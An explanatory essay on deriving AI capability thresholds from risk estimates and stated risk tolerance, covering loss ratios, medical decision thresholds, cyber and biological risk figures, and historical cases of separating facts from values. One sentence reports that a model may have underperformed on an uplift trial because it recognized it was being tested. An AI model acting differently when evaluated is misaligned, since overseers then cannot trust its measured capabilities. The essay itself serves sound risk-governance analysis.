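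Few people can state a ratio outright, so the facilitator narrows it down from both ends. The facilitator first asks whether the dangerous release is worse than two delays, then whether it is worse than 1,000. If the member says yes to the first and no to the second, the facilitator tries 10, then 200, and continues until the member finds the release and the delays about equally bad, say at 50.

The facilitator then reverses the question. Someone with a loss ratio of 50 should reject a rule that needlessly delays 100 safe models to stop one dangerous release. By the same reasoning, they should be willing to allow one dangerous release to avoid delaying 100 safe models. Many people would probably refuse, because the second version is worded as permitting the deaths. A member who refuses may have a true ratio above 100 or may be reacting to the wording, so the facilitator should ask which answer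 they stand by.

Analysts can later use the ratio to calculate how likely danger must be before safeguards apply. They should apply it to the panel's best estimates. ONR likewise wants companies to compare best estimates with its limits.

### Comparing several outcomes at once

A release decision usually affects more than two outcomes. *Swing weighting* is a standard method for comparing them. Members imagine that every outcome is at its worst and choose the one they would most like to move to its best. That swing gets 100 points, and they score the others relative to it. Here is an invented example:

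| Outcome over one year | Worst | Best | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths from misuse | 1,000 | 0 | 100 |
| Expected losses from cyberattacks | $5 billion | $0 | 40 |
| Delay to a useful model | 12 months | None | 25 |

The points a member gives an outcome should depend on its range as well as on what kind of outcome it is. If the worst case were 10 deaths instead of 1,000, the swing in deaths would be worth only 1 point on the same scale, far less than avoiding $5 billion in losses. Even a member who thinks that lives matter more than money should therefore not give deaths the most points in every case.

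The points also imply trade-offs, which the facilitator should read back to the members. If every death counts equally and so does every dollar, these scores value a death at $12.5 million and equate a month's delay with about 21 deaths. Members who find that shocking can change their scores.

The same scores can be used to check the loss ratio. A needless six-month delay scores 12.5 points and a release that causes 1,000 expected deaths scores 100, so the release is 8 times as bad. If the board had answered 50 when asked for the ratio directly, its two answers would differ about sixfold, and it would need to work out why before anyone used either.

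### How medical guidelines separate evidence from values

Medicine has a well-established system for separating these judgments. Many panels that write treatment guidelines, including those of the World Health Organization, use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Reviewers estimate a treatment's effect on each outcome, such as strokes or serious bleeding, and rate the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. They lower the rating if, for example, the trials had serious flaws or contradicted one another. The panel considers separately how much patients value each outcome, preferably using research on patients' own views. The evidence can therefore be rated high even for a treatment that most patients would refuse. The panel then weighs the benefits and harms, along with factors such as cost, and makes a strong or conditional recommendation.

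Patients and doctors can agree on the evidence and still accept different risks. In a 2001 study in the *BMJ*, Devereaux and colleagues asked both groups about warfarin, a drug that prevents strokes but causes bleeding. For the same reduction in strokes, patients would accept an average of 17.4 extra serious bleeds per 100 people over two years, while doctors would accept 10.3. A panel of doctors that used its own preferences would have been too cautious about bleeding for many patients.

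GRADE panels can also set *decision thresholds*, the sizes at which an effect starts to count as small, moderate or large. Ideally, they do this before they see the results. The thresholds depend on how much the outcome matters, so a panel would set much lower ones for deaths than for headaches.

Suppose a panel decides that a drug with unpleasant side effects is worthwhile only if it prevents at least 10 strokes per 1,000 patients. The estimate from trials is 15, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 25. The reviewers can be fairly sure that the drug prevents some strokes but less sure that it prevents at least 10, so their certainty rating depends on which claim they are assessing. The panel therefore has to make the value judgment about how large a benefit is worthwhile before the reviewers can rate their certainty that the drug provides it. Likewise, an AI panel has to decide how much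 uplift counts as "substantial" before it can assess whether there is substantial uplift.

### When the answers are unreliable

When people state their preferences, they often ignore the number of deaths or treat it strangely. In an experiment that Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues reported in 1997, participants said how many lives a $10 million medical program would have to save to deserve funding. The median was 9,000 when the disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. Participants wanted about eleven times as many lives saved for the same money, apparently because they were thinking about the proportion saved. A board might make the same mistake if it heard only that a safeguard would prevent "90% of the added risk".

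Wording can also reverse a choice. In a 1981 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked participants about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When they described one program as certain to save 200 people, 72% of participants preferred it to a gamble with the same expected result. Only 22% chose the same program when it was described as certain to leave 400 people dead.

People seem to make up some answers on the spot. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) asked students whether they would buy various products for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with high numbers named maximum prices 57% to 107% above those of students with low numbers. The figure in a question like "Is 1 in 10,000 acceptable?" may influence a board in the same way, so a facilitator should ask for the board's own view before mentioning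 limits from other industries.

The facilitator can reduce these problems by giving both the number and the proportion of deaths, describing outcomes as both lives saved and lives lost, and starting some members from a high figure and others from a low one. If the answers still vary, the board should report a range. A loss ratio "between 20 and 200" is less convenient than 50, but it may be as precise as the board's views are, and for many models both ends of the range will lead to the same decision.

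A board can depart from counting deaths without making a mistake. The Dutch nuclear regulator requires an accident that kills ten times as many people to be a hundred times less likely. Under that rule, the limit is 1 in 100,000 a year for 10 deaths and 1 in a billion for 1,000, so 100 accidents that kill 10 people each are more tolerable than one that kills 1,000. A board may decide, after thinking about it, that a mass disaster does extra damage to society. The facilitator can distinguish such a value from an error by showing members what their answers imply and asking whether they still agree.

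### Risks that nobody may trade

All of these questions are based on the assumption that enough benefit can make up for any harm. Some people reject that assumption because they think people have a right not to be exposed to serious danger without their consent, however much a third party gains. HSE notes that some people consider certain hazards morally unacceptable and would not accept them at all. The objection applies strongly to AI, because most of the people an AI-assisted epidemic might kill never agreed to the risk, and some will never have used the model.

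A loss ratio cannot express the view that no number of needless delays outweighs a catastrophe, because any finite ratio implies that some number does. A board member who refuses to name a ratio may therefore have understood the question, and the facilitator should record the refusal instead of pressing for a number.

A body can express the objection as a fixed cap. HSE describes an "equity-based" criterion, which starts from the premise that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. In practice, this often becomes a maximum risk for any individual. The body applies the cap first and weighs costs and benefits only for the options that remain. If the cap on the annual risk of a mass-casualty event is 1 in 100,000, the body would reject a model that adds a risk of 1 in 1,000, even if the model would also cure several diseases. AI would need a cap on mass-casualty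 risk as well as one on individual risk, because even when the risk to each person is low, there can still be a chance that very many people die at once.

A body can also prohibit something outright. Britain banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, because exposure was so difficult to control. It also bars people under 18 from certain work with lead, which HSE attributes mainly to ethical considerations. Prohibitions may suit some harms to rights better than any numerical threshold, because discrimination and similar harms are, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, hard to express as a likelihood and a severity.

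Any cap above zero permits some danger without consent, and a strict defender of rights could still object to that. But a cap of zero would rule out driving, electricity and nearly every AI model, so a workable rights view has to allow small risks. The body then has to choose a number, and it will probably consider the benefits when it does. The cap still protects people in a way that weighing alone does not, because a company cannot exceed it by offering larger benefits. That protection depends on how the body handles exceptions. HSE allows an activity above its upper limit for "exceptional reasons", so a body that copies this rule should state in advance what those reasons are and who may invoke them.

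## Combining the estimate and the tolerance into a threshold

Once a panel has drawn a risk curve and a board has stated its tolerance, analysts can calculate a threshold from the two. If the board expressed its tolerance as a loss ratio, they can work out how probable danger must be before safeguards are worthwhile. If it set a cap on added risk, they can find the capability level at which a model would exceed the cap.

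### From a loss ratio to a trigger

Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous. If the company releases it without extra safeguards, the expected loss is p times the loss from a miss. If the company adds the safeguards, the expected loss is (1 − p) times the loss from a false alarm, since the safeguards are needless only when the model is safe. Safeguards are therefore worth imposing when:

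p × (loss from a miss) > (1 − p) × (loss from a false alarm)

Dividing both sides by the loss from a false alarm gives p × R > 1 − p, where R is the loss ratio. The two sides are equal at the trigger probability, p* = 1/(1 + R). A board that considers a miss 19 times as bad as a false alarm should require safeguards once the probability of danger passes 1/20, or 5%.

Doctors face the same problem when they decide whether to treat someone who may not be ill. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* credits Pauker and Kassirer with introducing such a threshold to medicine in 1975. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) sets out Pauker and Kassirer's derivation and shows that each loss is a difference between two outcomes. The loss from a miss, for example, is how much worse it is to leave a sick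 patient untreated than to treat them.

For AI, this means the loss ratio depends on how well the safeguards work. Suppose a board chose a ratio of 50 on the assumption that safeguards would prevent all the harm from a dangerous model. If the safeguards would prevent only half the harm, the ratio falls to 25 and the trigger rises from about 2% to about 4%. Each safeguard therefore needs its own trigger. Monitoring users might prevent half the harm while causing a tenth of the loss that a delay would, which would give a ratio of 250 and a trigger of 0.4%.

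The panel and the board also have to mean the same thing by "dangerous". Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) warn in *The threshold model revisited* that doctors count an outcome twice if they use it both to define the disease and to measure the harm. A similar mistake is easy to make with AI. Suppose a dangerous model has a 1 in 100 chance of causing an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, so that failing to identify the model as dangerous leads to 1,000 expected deaths. The right loss is 1,000 deaths if the panel reports the probability that the model is dangerous, but 100,000 if it reports the probability of the epidemic. A board that used 1,000 in the second case would understate the expected harm a hundredfold.

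Nixon and colleagues also use the formula in reverse, for people who cannot put a number on the losses. At a given probability p, action is worthwhile only if the loss ratio exceeds (1 − p)/p. In their example, a woman with bacteria in her urine but no symptoms has a 6% chance of developing symptoms, so treatment is worthwhile only if failing to treat is more than about 16 times as bad as treating needlessly. They judge that it is not and recommend waiting.

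A board member who won't name a ratio may still be able to say whether it is above a given number. If the panel puts the probability of danger at 2%, the member need only say whether a miss is more than 49 times as bad as a false alarm. Outsiders can use the same formula to see what a decision implies about the ratio. A company that releases a model without safeguards at a 10% probability of danger is acting as though a miss were less than nine times as bad as a false alarm.

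### Two experts and three loss ratios

In this invented example, two experts estimate the probability that a model is dangerous at four scores on a benchmark.

| Benchmark score | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2% | 1% |
| 40 | 1% | 5% |
| 60 | 5% | 20% |
| 80 | 20% | 50% |

Three board members have loss ratios of 99, 19 and 4. For each member, the capability threshold is the lowest of the four scores at which the expert's probability reaches that member's trigger.

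| Loss ratio | Trigger | Threshold using A's estimates | Threshold using B's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1% | 40 | 20 |
| 19 | 5% | 60 | 40 |
| 4 | 20% | 80 | 60 |

Thresholds in the same row share a loss ratio and differ because the experts disagree about a fact, so better evidence could bring them together. More testing would not reconcile the thresholds within a column, where everyone accepts the same probabilities and only values differ.

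Replacing one expert with the other moves the threshold by 20 points, while going from the highest loss ratio to the lowest moves it by 40. Values matter more here only because the example gives them a wider range. In terms of odds, the rule is that safeguards are worthwhile when the odds of danger, p / (1 − p), multiplied by the loss ratio exceed 1. Multiplying the odds by five therefore has the same effect as multiplying the loss ratio by five.

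For biological risk, the disagreement about facts may well be larger than the disagreement about values. The middle half of the forecasts in Parry and colleagues' first survey spanned a factor of 200. If experts disagreed that much about whether a model was dangerous, two boards' loss ratios would also have to differ about 200-fold to affect the threshold as much.

The table also shows why a company should publish more than the final threshold. A threshold of 40 could come from expert A and a loss ratio of 99, or from expert B and a loss ratio of 19. If new evidence then shows that A was right, a company that relied on B should raise its threshold to 60, while one that relied on A should leave it at 40. Outsiders who know only the threshold cannot tell which response is justified.

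### A cap on added risk

The loss-ratio rule divides models into dangerous and safe, but a model's risk may rise gradually with its capability. A cap on added risk avoids that division. A model crosses the threshold when the risk with it exceeds the risk without it by more than the cap.

The medians from the 2025 survey of biological risk can illustrate this. They also appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The added risk is each of the other medians minus the baseline of 0.3% a year, and the table compares it with three possible caps.

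| Assumption | Added risk | Cap of 1 point | Cap of 0.5 points | Cap of 0.05 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches a top team of virologists | 1.2 points | Over | Over | Over |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 0.95 points | Within | Over | Over |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.1 points | Within | Within | Over |

The second capability would be acceptable only with the safeguards if the cap were 0.5 points, and unacceptable even with them if it were 0.05 points. These calculations are rough because the difference between two medians is not necessarily the median of the individual experts' differences. A panel should calculate the increase for each expert and then pool the results.

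A company also could not reach the safeguarded figure on its own, because one of the assumed safeguards is the legal duty on sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA. Until that duty exists, a board should not count its effect toward a company's compliance.

A cap on the probability of an event doesn't account for how many people the event would kill. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) considers AI that enables an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to make pathogens as complex as influenza, and that helps them plan attacks. The yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. This increase of 0.85 percentage points would be within a cap of 1 percentage point.

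But Righetti equates the increase with 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The survey's 1.2 points would come to only 1,200 expected deaths if each epidemic killed the minimum of 100,000 people. A cap on expected deaths could therefore rank the two cases in the opposite order from a cap on probability. Righetti also puts the harm at about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million per death, so a board that used the dollar figure would accept a price for a life along with the estimate.

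### Why a limit for one plant does not fit

The survey covers epidemics anywhere in the world, whichever model contributed to them, whereas industrial limits usually cover a single plant, aircraft or site. Koessler and colleagues report that the US nuclear limit on societal risk covers only the risk to people within 50 miles of a plant. They think an equivalent AI limit may need to cover the whole world, because companies offer their models globally.

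The difference in scope can reverse a comparison. The added risk with safeguards, 0.1 percentage points a year, is 100 times the British nuclear regulator's upper limit of 1 in 100,000 a year per site. But if an industry had 400 sites, each at that limit, its total risk would be 0.4% a year, four times the figure for AI.

Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours also looks less strict when applied to a whole fleet. Murray and colleagues convert it to one failure per 114,155 years of flight by a single aircraft. If 10,000 aircraft were always in the air, the limit would allow one catastrophic failure about every 11 years.

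A regulator that applies a single-site limit to AI has to divide the total risk among the models or companies that cause it. If ten companies shared the 0.1 percentage points equally, each would add a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, which is still ten times the limit per site. The regulator would also have to account for severity, since the British limit concerns accidents that kill 100 people and the survey concerns epidemics that kill at least 100,000.

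### From a limit on risk to a limit on capability

Companies cannot observe risk directly when they test a model, so Koessler and colleagues recommend using a risk threshold to set the capability threshold in advance:

1. Define the risk threshold.
2. Build a risk model that traces the paths from a capability to harm, starting with a few important scenarios.
3. Find the capability at which the estimated risk would exceed the threshold, and the safeguards that would keep it below.

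The risk curve from Parry and colleagues' survey provides almost enough information to set such a threshold. Forecasters put the yearly risk at 0.3% if 5% of novices with AI succeeded in the laboratory. Suppose a board takes that risk as its baseline. If it allows an increase of 0.4 percentage points, the capability threshold is a success rate of 25%, and if it allows 1 point, the threshold is 50%. The company can then run the laboratory trial on each new model without asking a panel to estimate the risk again, at least until conditions outside the laboratory change.

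Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies mostly considered whether a capability *could* cause large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that was. They think this can make capability thresholds too strict, because attackers may not have access to the model or society may have improved its defenses. The steps above use an estimate of likelihood, so they can also show that a threshold is stricter than the board's tolerance requires.

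### A common threshold for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues try to derive a minimum threshold that every company could adopt. For cyberattacks, they apply their formula for expected harm (attempts times the chance of success times harm per success) to ten kinds of attack. They assume that before AI, criminals make 80 million phishing attempts a year to steal login details, and that one in ten succeeds and costs $10,000, for a total of $80 billion. A model as capable as Mythos Preview would add 20% more attempts, 12% of which would succeed, causing another $19.2 billion in harm. The other nine kinds of attack bring the added harm to $67.9 billion a year if anyone can use the model through the company's servers.

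They then adjust the total for other ways of releasing the model:

| Who can use the model | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, with the weights free to download | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through the company's servers | $67.9 billion |
| The same, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
| Company staff only | Less than $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare these figures with a reference level of $1 billion a year. To meet it, a company would have to reduce criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have with public release. A reference level of $500 million would require a reduction to about 0.7%. Under this approach, the same model can be over the limit if released to the public and within it if offered only to vetted customers.

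The verdict on public release is fairly robust. Added harm is still $13.6 billion if existing cybercrime costs $100 billion a year, the bottom of the authors' range, instead of $500 billion. The verdict on vetted customers is much weaker because it depends on their own guesses about how well vetting works. For example, they assume that it cuts low-skilled criminals' exposure to 0.1% but state attackers' to only 9%. They therefore treat the 1.5% as a target for auditors, who would measure, for example, how often identity checks fail and how often users get around the model's refusals.

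However, the calculation does not identify a capability threshold. One of its inputs is how often a model completes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The total is $67.9 billion for a model that succeeds in six of ten attempts, $55.9 billion for two of ten and $49.9 billion for none. The total stays high even for the weakest model partly because the calculation gives all three models the same effect on phishing and other common crime, although a weaker model would presumably help less. All three totals are at least about 50 times the reference level, so that level cannot be used to distinguish between the models.

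Anterola and colleagues instead propose that safeguards should begin as soon as a model completes the simulated attack even once within a fixed computing budget. They chose this point because no model had done so before 2026, and they say it would stay the same even if the dollar figures changed. But this means the trigger does not follow from any stated tolerance. To derive it from their totals, a board would have to set its cap between $49.9 billion and $55.9 billion a year.

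The trigger also depends on how many attempts a tester makes. Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, so that one noisy result is not enough to cross the threshold. But with the type of interval they specify, a single success is always enough. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would have a 40% chance of crossing the threshold in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty. Anterola and colleagues want testers to fix the number of attempts in advance but do not say what it should be. A board that worries more about misses should choose a larger number.

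### Why biology has no equivalent number

Anterola and colleagues conclude that the evidence on biological weapons is too thin to support a numerical threshold. Cybersecurity researchers can check at least some of their estimates against breach reports and simulated attacks. For sophisticated biological attacks, there have been almost no recent attempts, nobody has observed the whole process succeed, and the death toll is hypothetical. Experts can still give probabilities, as they did in the 2025 survey, but there are no past attacks to check them against.

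There is also no good test of capability. Anterola and colleagues looked for one that covers the whole process, has been validated by independent groups and has not already been mastered by the best models, and found none. The closest are Anthropic's trials of how much its models help experts. Claude Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of Anthropic's preset signal of 2, but Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and had no published confidence intervals, so the changes may be noise. Opus 4.6 may also have performed worse because it recognized it was being tested.

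Anterola and colleagues still describe what a threshold might look like once better estimates exist. Safeguards would begin if, at the 90th percentile of the simulations, a model multiplied an attack's chance of success by a preset factor, such as 2. The increase would have to come mainly from the stages that now stop most attackers, such as acquiring materials and delivering the weapon.

A limit on the ratio would treat a rise from 1 in a million to 2 in a million the same as a rise from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100. Koessler and colleagues see this weakness in any percentage limit.

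### Value choices in the common thresholds

Anterola and colleagues state their assumptions unusually openly, so readers can separate the factual ones from the value choices. One major factual assumption is that existing criminals do not become more successful when they get the model. If the 12% success rate applied to all phishing attempts instead of only the additional ones, the added harm from phishing would be $35.2 billion instead of $19.2 billion. Evidence about how criminals use AI could settle which figure is more accurate.

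Several other assumptions are value choices, in addition to the choice of units and the decision to leave out benefits to defenders:

- **The reference level.** Anterola and colleagues use California's $1 billion cut-off for a single incident only as an order of magnitude, but the law does not say how much expected harm a model may add in a year.
- **The size of a biological attack.** They aim their threshold at mass-casualty attacks because the companies do, although California's definition starts at just over 50 deaths. They acknowledge that the threshold would miss attacks that the law already covers.
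- **The 90th percentile.** If safeguards begin when the 90th percentile of the simulations passes the limit, they begin at a 10% chance that the true value is over it. By the trigger formula, this implies a loss ratio of 9. Using the median would imply a ratio of 1.

A figure of 90% can also imply the opposite attitude to risk. Murray and colleagues say their method could support claims such as being 90% confident that a model above a certain score will cause more than $1 billion in expected yearly damage. They offer this as a way to report an estimate, but a regulator that waited for that much confidence before acting would be treating a false alarm as nine times as bad as a miss.

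The choice with the most obvious effect concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anterola and colleagues could not model the harm, so they looked for a threshold that the three companies had already implicitly accepted. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, OpenAI's is a fivefold increase for several months, and Google DeepMind's is a "substantial" acceleration. Twice the normal rate for a year and five times the normal rate for three months both yield an extra year's worth of progress. Anterola and colleagues chose the fivefold increase because it requires a more advanced model than a doubling does, so every company should be able to accept it.

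They calculate that Anthropic's progress up to Mythos Preview was 2.66 times the earlier rate. That is well below the common threshold, but it would exceed Anthropic's threshold of a doubling if the pace lasted and automation was the cause. Choosing the least demanding standard makes agreement easier but lets the most permissive company set the tolerance for everyone.

### When the curve is too uncertain

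A board can respond to an uncertain curve by reporting a range, setting a provisional trigger or gathering more information.

A range of thresholds is most useful when it shows which decisions are already clear. In the two-expert example with a loss ratio of 19, both experts would allow a model that scores below 40 and require safeguards for one that scores 60 or above. The board needs to resolve their disagreement only for models that score in between. If the loss ratio could range from 4 to 99, the threshold could fall anywhere from 20 to 80, which would give a company little guidance.

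A provisional trigger lets the company act in the meantime. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its lower biological threshold, so it treated the model as if it had, and it kept the precaution for later models. A board with a high loss ratio should usually put a provisional trigger at the low end of the range. It should also set a date to review the trigger and state what result would change it.

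More information is worth gathering only if it could change the decision. Suppose the loss ratio is 19, which makes the trigger 5%, and the panel estimates a 3% probability that the model is dangerous. The board could commission a trial that flags 90% of dangerous models but also 10% of safe ones. If the trial flags the model, the probability rises to about 22% and the board requires safeguards. If it doesn't, the probability falls to about 0.3%.

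If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 19, the expected loss is 0.57 without the trial and 0.15 with it. The trial is therefore worthwhile if running it adds a loss of less than 0.42. If a false alarm means a needless six-month delay, the board should be willing to wait up to about two and a half months for the result.

The same trial would be useless if the panel's initial probability were below about 0.6%, because even a flagged model would stay under the trigger, or above about 32%, because even an unflagged one would stay over it. Pauker and Kassirer worked out both limits for medical tests in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). The range between them narrows as the test becomes more costly or risky.

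The laboratory trial that Parry and colleagues asked about lasted eight weeks and involved 153 novices. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning that AI had not helped significantly, 26 lowered their estimate of the yearly risk of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. That drop would have changed the decision of a board that limited the total risk to 0.25%, but not the decision of a board with a 1% limit.

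### Whether the result should be binding

Koessler and colleagues argue that calculations like these should inform capability thresholds but not determine them, mainly because estimates of AI risk are unreliable. There have been few incidents to learn from, and nobody understands well why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also divided, since companies know what their models can do while governments have the intelligence about attackers and society's weak points.

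Koessler and colleagues would have companies weigh the risk calculation alongside expert judgment and principles of safe design, such as having several independent safeguards. A company might learn that one of its capability thresholds allows more risk than its risk threshold permits, yet keep it because the capability has large benefits or because there are good reasons to distrust the estimate. Crossing a risk threshold could also have consequences short of a ban, such as requiring the company to commission further tests from outsiders or to notify its board or a regulator, who could veto the release. Koessler and colleagues would give the calculations more weight as estimates improve.

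Koessler and colleagues' case for caution is strong when one assumption can change a result as much as some of those above. But so much discretion weakens another of their arguments, that a limit set in advance stops a company from rationalizing whatever risk it finds. Almost any estimate of AI risk is open to doubt, so a company could nearly always find a reason to set it aside. An unreliable estimate may also be too low as well as too high. Benefits are also a doubtful reason for an exception. Koessler and colleagues want regulators to consider benefits when setting the risk threshold, so a company that cites the same benefits again to keep a lax capability threshold counts them twice.

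A reasonable compromise would let a company decide on its own to adopt a stricter capability threshold than the calculation implies, but require written approval from the tolerance-setting body for a more lenient one. A company seeking approval would have to say whether it disputes the estimate or the tolerance. If it disputes the estimate, the panel should review the evidence. If it disputes the tolerance, the body should either refuse the request or openly change the cap or loss ratio for every company.

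## What trials of separation have shown

Analysts can calculate a sound threshold from a risk curve and a loss ratio only if the people who drew the curve kept their own risk tolerance out of it. Since the 1970s, researchers have tried to separate facts from values in real disputes, and others have measured how closely experts' judgments follow their values or their employers. Few such trials have been run, almost none of them on AI, and most of the accounts come from the people who ran them.

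### Denver's police bullets

In 1974, the Denver Police Department decided to replace its round-nosed handgun bullets because it thought people shot with them were too often able to fire back. The police chief recommended a hollow-point bullet, claiming that it flattened on impact and would therefore stop people more reliably, penetrate less and ricochet less. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and minority groups objected. Opponents said these were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets that caused worse injuries. A proposed *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (1974) would have banned them. There were public hearings, and both sides appealed to ballistics experts.

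The experts didn't settle the matter. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) describes how people argued for or against particular bullets, which mixed up what a bullet ought to accomplish with what each bullet would physically do. The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, who offered to help, thought that policymakers were making ballistics judgments they weren't qualified to make, while ballistics experts were making policy judgments and doing it poorly.

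In *Letter from Paust to Town*, sent to the Colorado ACLU, Paust (1975) calculated that the bullet proposed for Denver's police would transfer 290 foot-pounds of energy to the body, about 3.6 times as much as a normal .38 Special. Anyone with the right equipment could check that figure, but measurement could not settle whether such bullets were "illegal and cruel", as the same paragraph described them. The increase over what the police already carried may have been much smaller, because Paust thought Denver's existing bullet could itself transfer between two and 3.6 times as much energy as a normal round.

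Hammond and Adelman divided the work into three steps:

1. They asked policymakers which effects of a bullet mattered. The answers came down to stopping effectiveness, the probability of serious injury and the probability of harm to bystanders.
2. They asked ballistics experts to rate the available bullets on each of these, without asking which one the police should buy.
3. They combined the ratings, giving the three effects equal weight.

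According to a 1976 paper in *Science*, the highest-scoring bullet "has greater stopping effectiveness and is less apt to cause injury" than the standard one. It also posed less of a threat to bystanders. The police department and the city council accepted the bullet, and the police began using it.

An invented example makes the role of the weights easier to see. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better on every measure, so a high injury score means few serious injuries.

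| Bullet | Stopping | Injury | Bystanders | Total with equal weights | Total with 70% on stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 30 | 50 | 50 | 43 | 36 |
| X | 80 | 20 | 30 | 43 | 64 |
| Y | 60 | 60 | 65 | 62 | 61 |

Someone who weighs the three effects equally prefers bullet Y, while someone who cares mostly about stopping power prefers bullet X. If the other two effects share the remaining weight, the preference switches from Y to X when stopping power gets about 65%. No set of weights makes the current bullet better than Y, because Y beats it on every measure.

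Denver's recommended bullet resembled Y in this respect. It beat the old bullet on all three measures, so anyone who valued those measures had a reason to accept the change, however they weighted them. The case is good evidence that people can overlook an option that suits both sides while they argue, and that separate ratings can reveal it. It is weaker evidence that separating facts from values helps when one side has to lose something, as is usual when a board decides whether to delay a useful model.

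Equal weights are not neutral either. According to Dhami and Mumpower, the experts' ratings for injury and for harm to bystanders were almost perfectly confounded, so a bullet's score on one nearly determined its score on the other. Counting both therefore gave about two-thirds of the weight to what was nearly a single quality and one-third to stopping power. An AI board could make the same mistake by scoring "deaths from an epidemic" and "disruption from an epidemic" separately, since the two would rise and fall together.

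### Why the Denver dispute was manageable

A council could discuss these three effects in an evening, and the effects could be measured. Federal researchers tested police ammunition in the same period, and the National Bureau of Standards' *An Evaluation of Police Handgun Ammunition* compared bullets by "relative incapacitation", or stopping power. Paust cited an index of this kind on which normal .38 rounds scored about 2 to 4.5 and one type of hollow-point scored 14 to 19. The city also had to choose only among existing bullets, and its police department and council wanted a decision and had the power to make one.

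AI thresholds have few of these advantages. Researchers cannot run an experiment to measure the epidemic a model might help cause. A company also has to choose a threshold before it has built the models the threshold will cover, and several governments may claim the right to decide what level of risk is tolerable.

The Denver trial had no comparison city that debated the same bullets in the ordinary way, so the council might have reached an acceptable compromise without the psychologists. Acceptance of the compromise also shows only that the procedure ended the dispute, not that the experts' ratings were right. Adelman later concluded from this and similar projects that policymakers should be responsible for value judgments and technical experts for factual ones, and that both groups should see what their combined answers imply. Showing them these implications may be the most useful part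 for AI, because board members who see which models would be allowed under the weights they chose can judge whether those weights reflect their values.

### Plutonium at Rocky Flats

Hammond next tried to help with a dispute in which the facts themselves were in doubt. Scientists disagreed about the cancer risk to people living near Rocky Flats, a plant northwest of Denver that made plutonium triggers for nuclear weapons from 1952 to 1989.

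Experts may disagree because they have different values, as the physicist Harvey Brooks thought in 1975 when he complained that a Ford Foundation project on energy showed a depressing divergence of "values and political prejudices". The book version of *Improving Scientists' Judgments of Risk* (Hammond, Anderson and colleagues, 1985) quotes this as an example of the frustration policymakers feel. The original *Improving Scientists' Judgments of Risk* (Hammond, Anderson and colleagues, 1984) proposed a different explanation, that scientists disagree about risk because they rely on intuition to get from laboratory results to situations nobody has studied. If so, techniques that replace some of the intuition with explicit analysis should reduce the dispute, and Hammond, Anderson and colleagues tested this on a sharply contested case.

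The two explanations call for different remedies. If a panel's members disagree because some want a model released, the regulator should hide the limit from them or choose different members. If they disagree because each has a private hunch about how laboratory success translates into a working weapon, the regulator should break the question into steps, as SaferAI does. Hiding the limit would not change those hunches, and a regulator that attributes every disagreement to values will accuse honest members of bias.

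However, less disagreement would not have shown that the scientists were right. Cancers from small doses of plutonium can take decades to appear and are hard to tell from other cancers, so no one could quickly check their answer. An AI panel's situation is much more like this one than like Denver's.

Colorado later commissioned a fuller study of the risk. The contractor, RAC, produced 20 technical reports on what the plant had released, and a panel that included scientists and community members oversaw the work. The separate task of deciding what to do about the site went badly. In *Risk Communication, Fugitive Values, and the Problem of Tradeoffs*, Satterfield and Levin try to explain how public involvement in decisions about the clean-up broke down. Even with a good estimate of the risk, a regulator still needs a working process for establishing how much risk is tolerable.

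### A court for scientific facts

In 1967, the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a *science court*, which would separate facts from values by holding a separate hearing on the facts. Scientists on each side of a controversy would argue before scientist judges, who would rule only on the factual claims and leave policy to others. Before the hearing, a referee would collect each side's factual statements, find out which ones the other side accepted, and try to settle disputes over wording.

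The sociologist Allan Mazur wondered whether a referee could separate facts from values with people who disliked each other. His account, *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values* (Mazur, Marino and Becker, 1981), written with two of the participants, accepts that total separation is impossible but argues that a practical decision requires removing only blatant value judgments. Values that all the contending groups share can stay mixed in with the facts without causing trouble.

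Mazur was more worried about claims that sound factual but that nobody could refute. One critic of supersonic aircraft had suggested that a science court consider whether their exhaust would reduce ozone by "up to 20 percent". Even a tiny reduction would make that true. Precise wording can also mislead. Suppose the claim is that radiation "significantly" increases cancer, judged by the usual statistical cut-off of 5%. A study with a result of 6% would count against the claim, even though that result suggests that radiation did cause cancers. Both problems could easily occur in a dispute about AI. A claim that a model provides "up to" a tenfold uplift, for example, would have the first problem.

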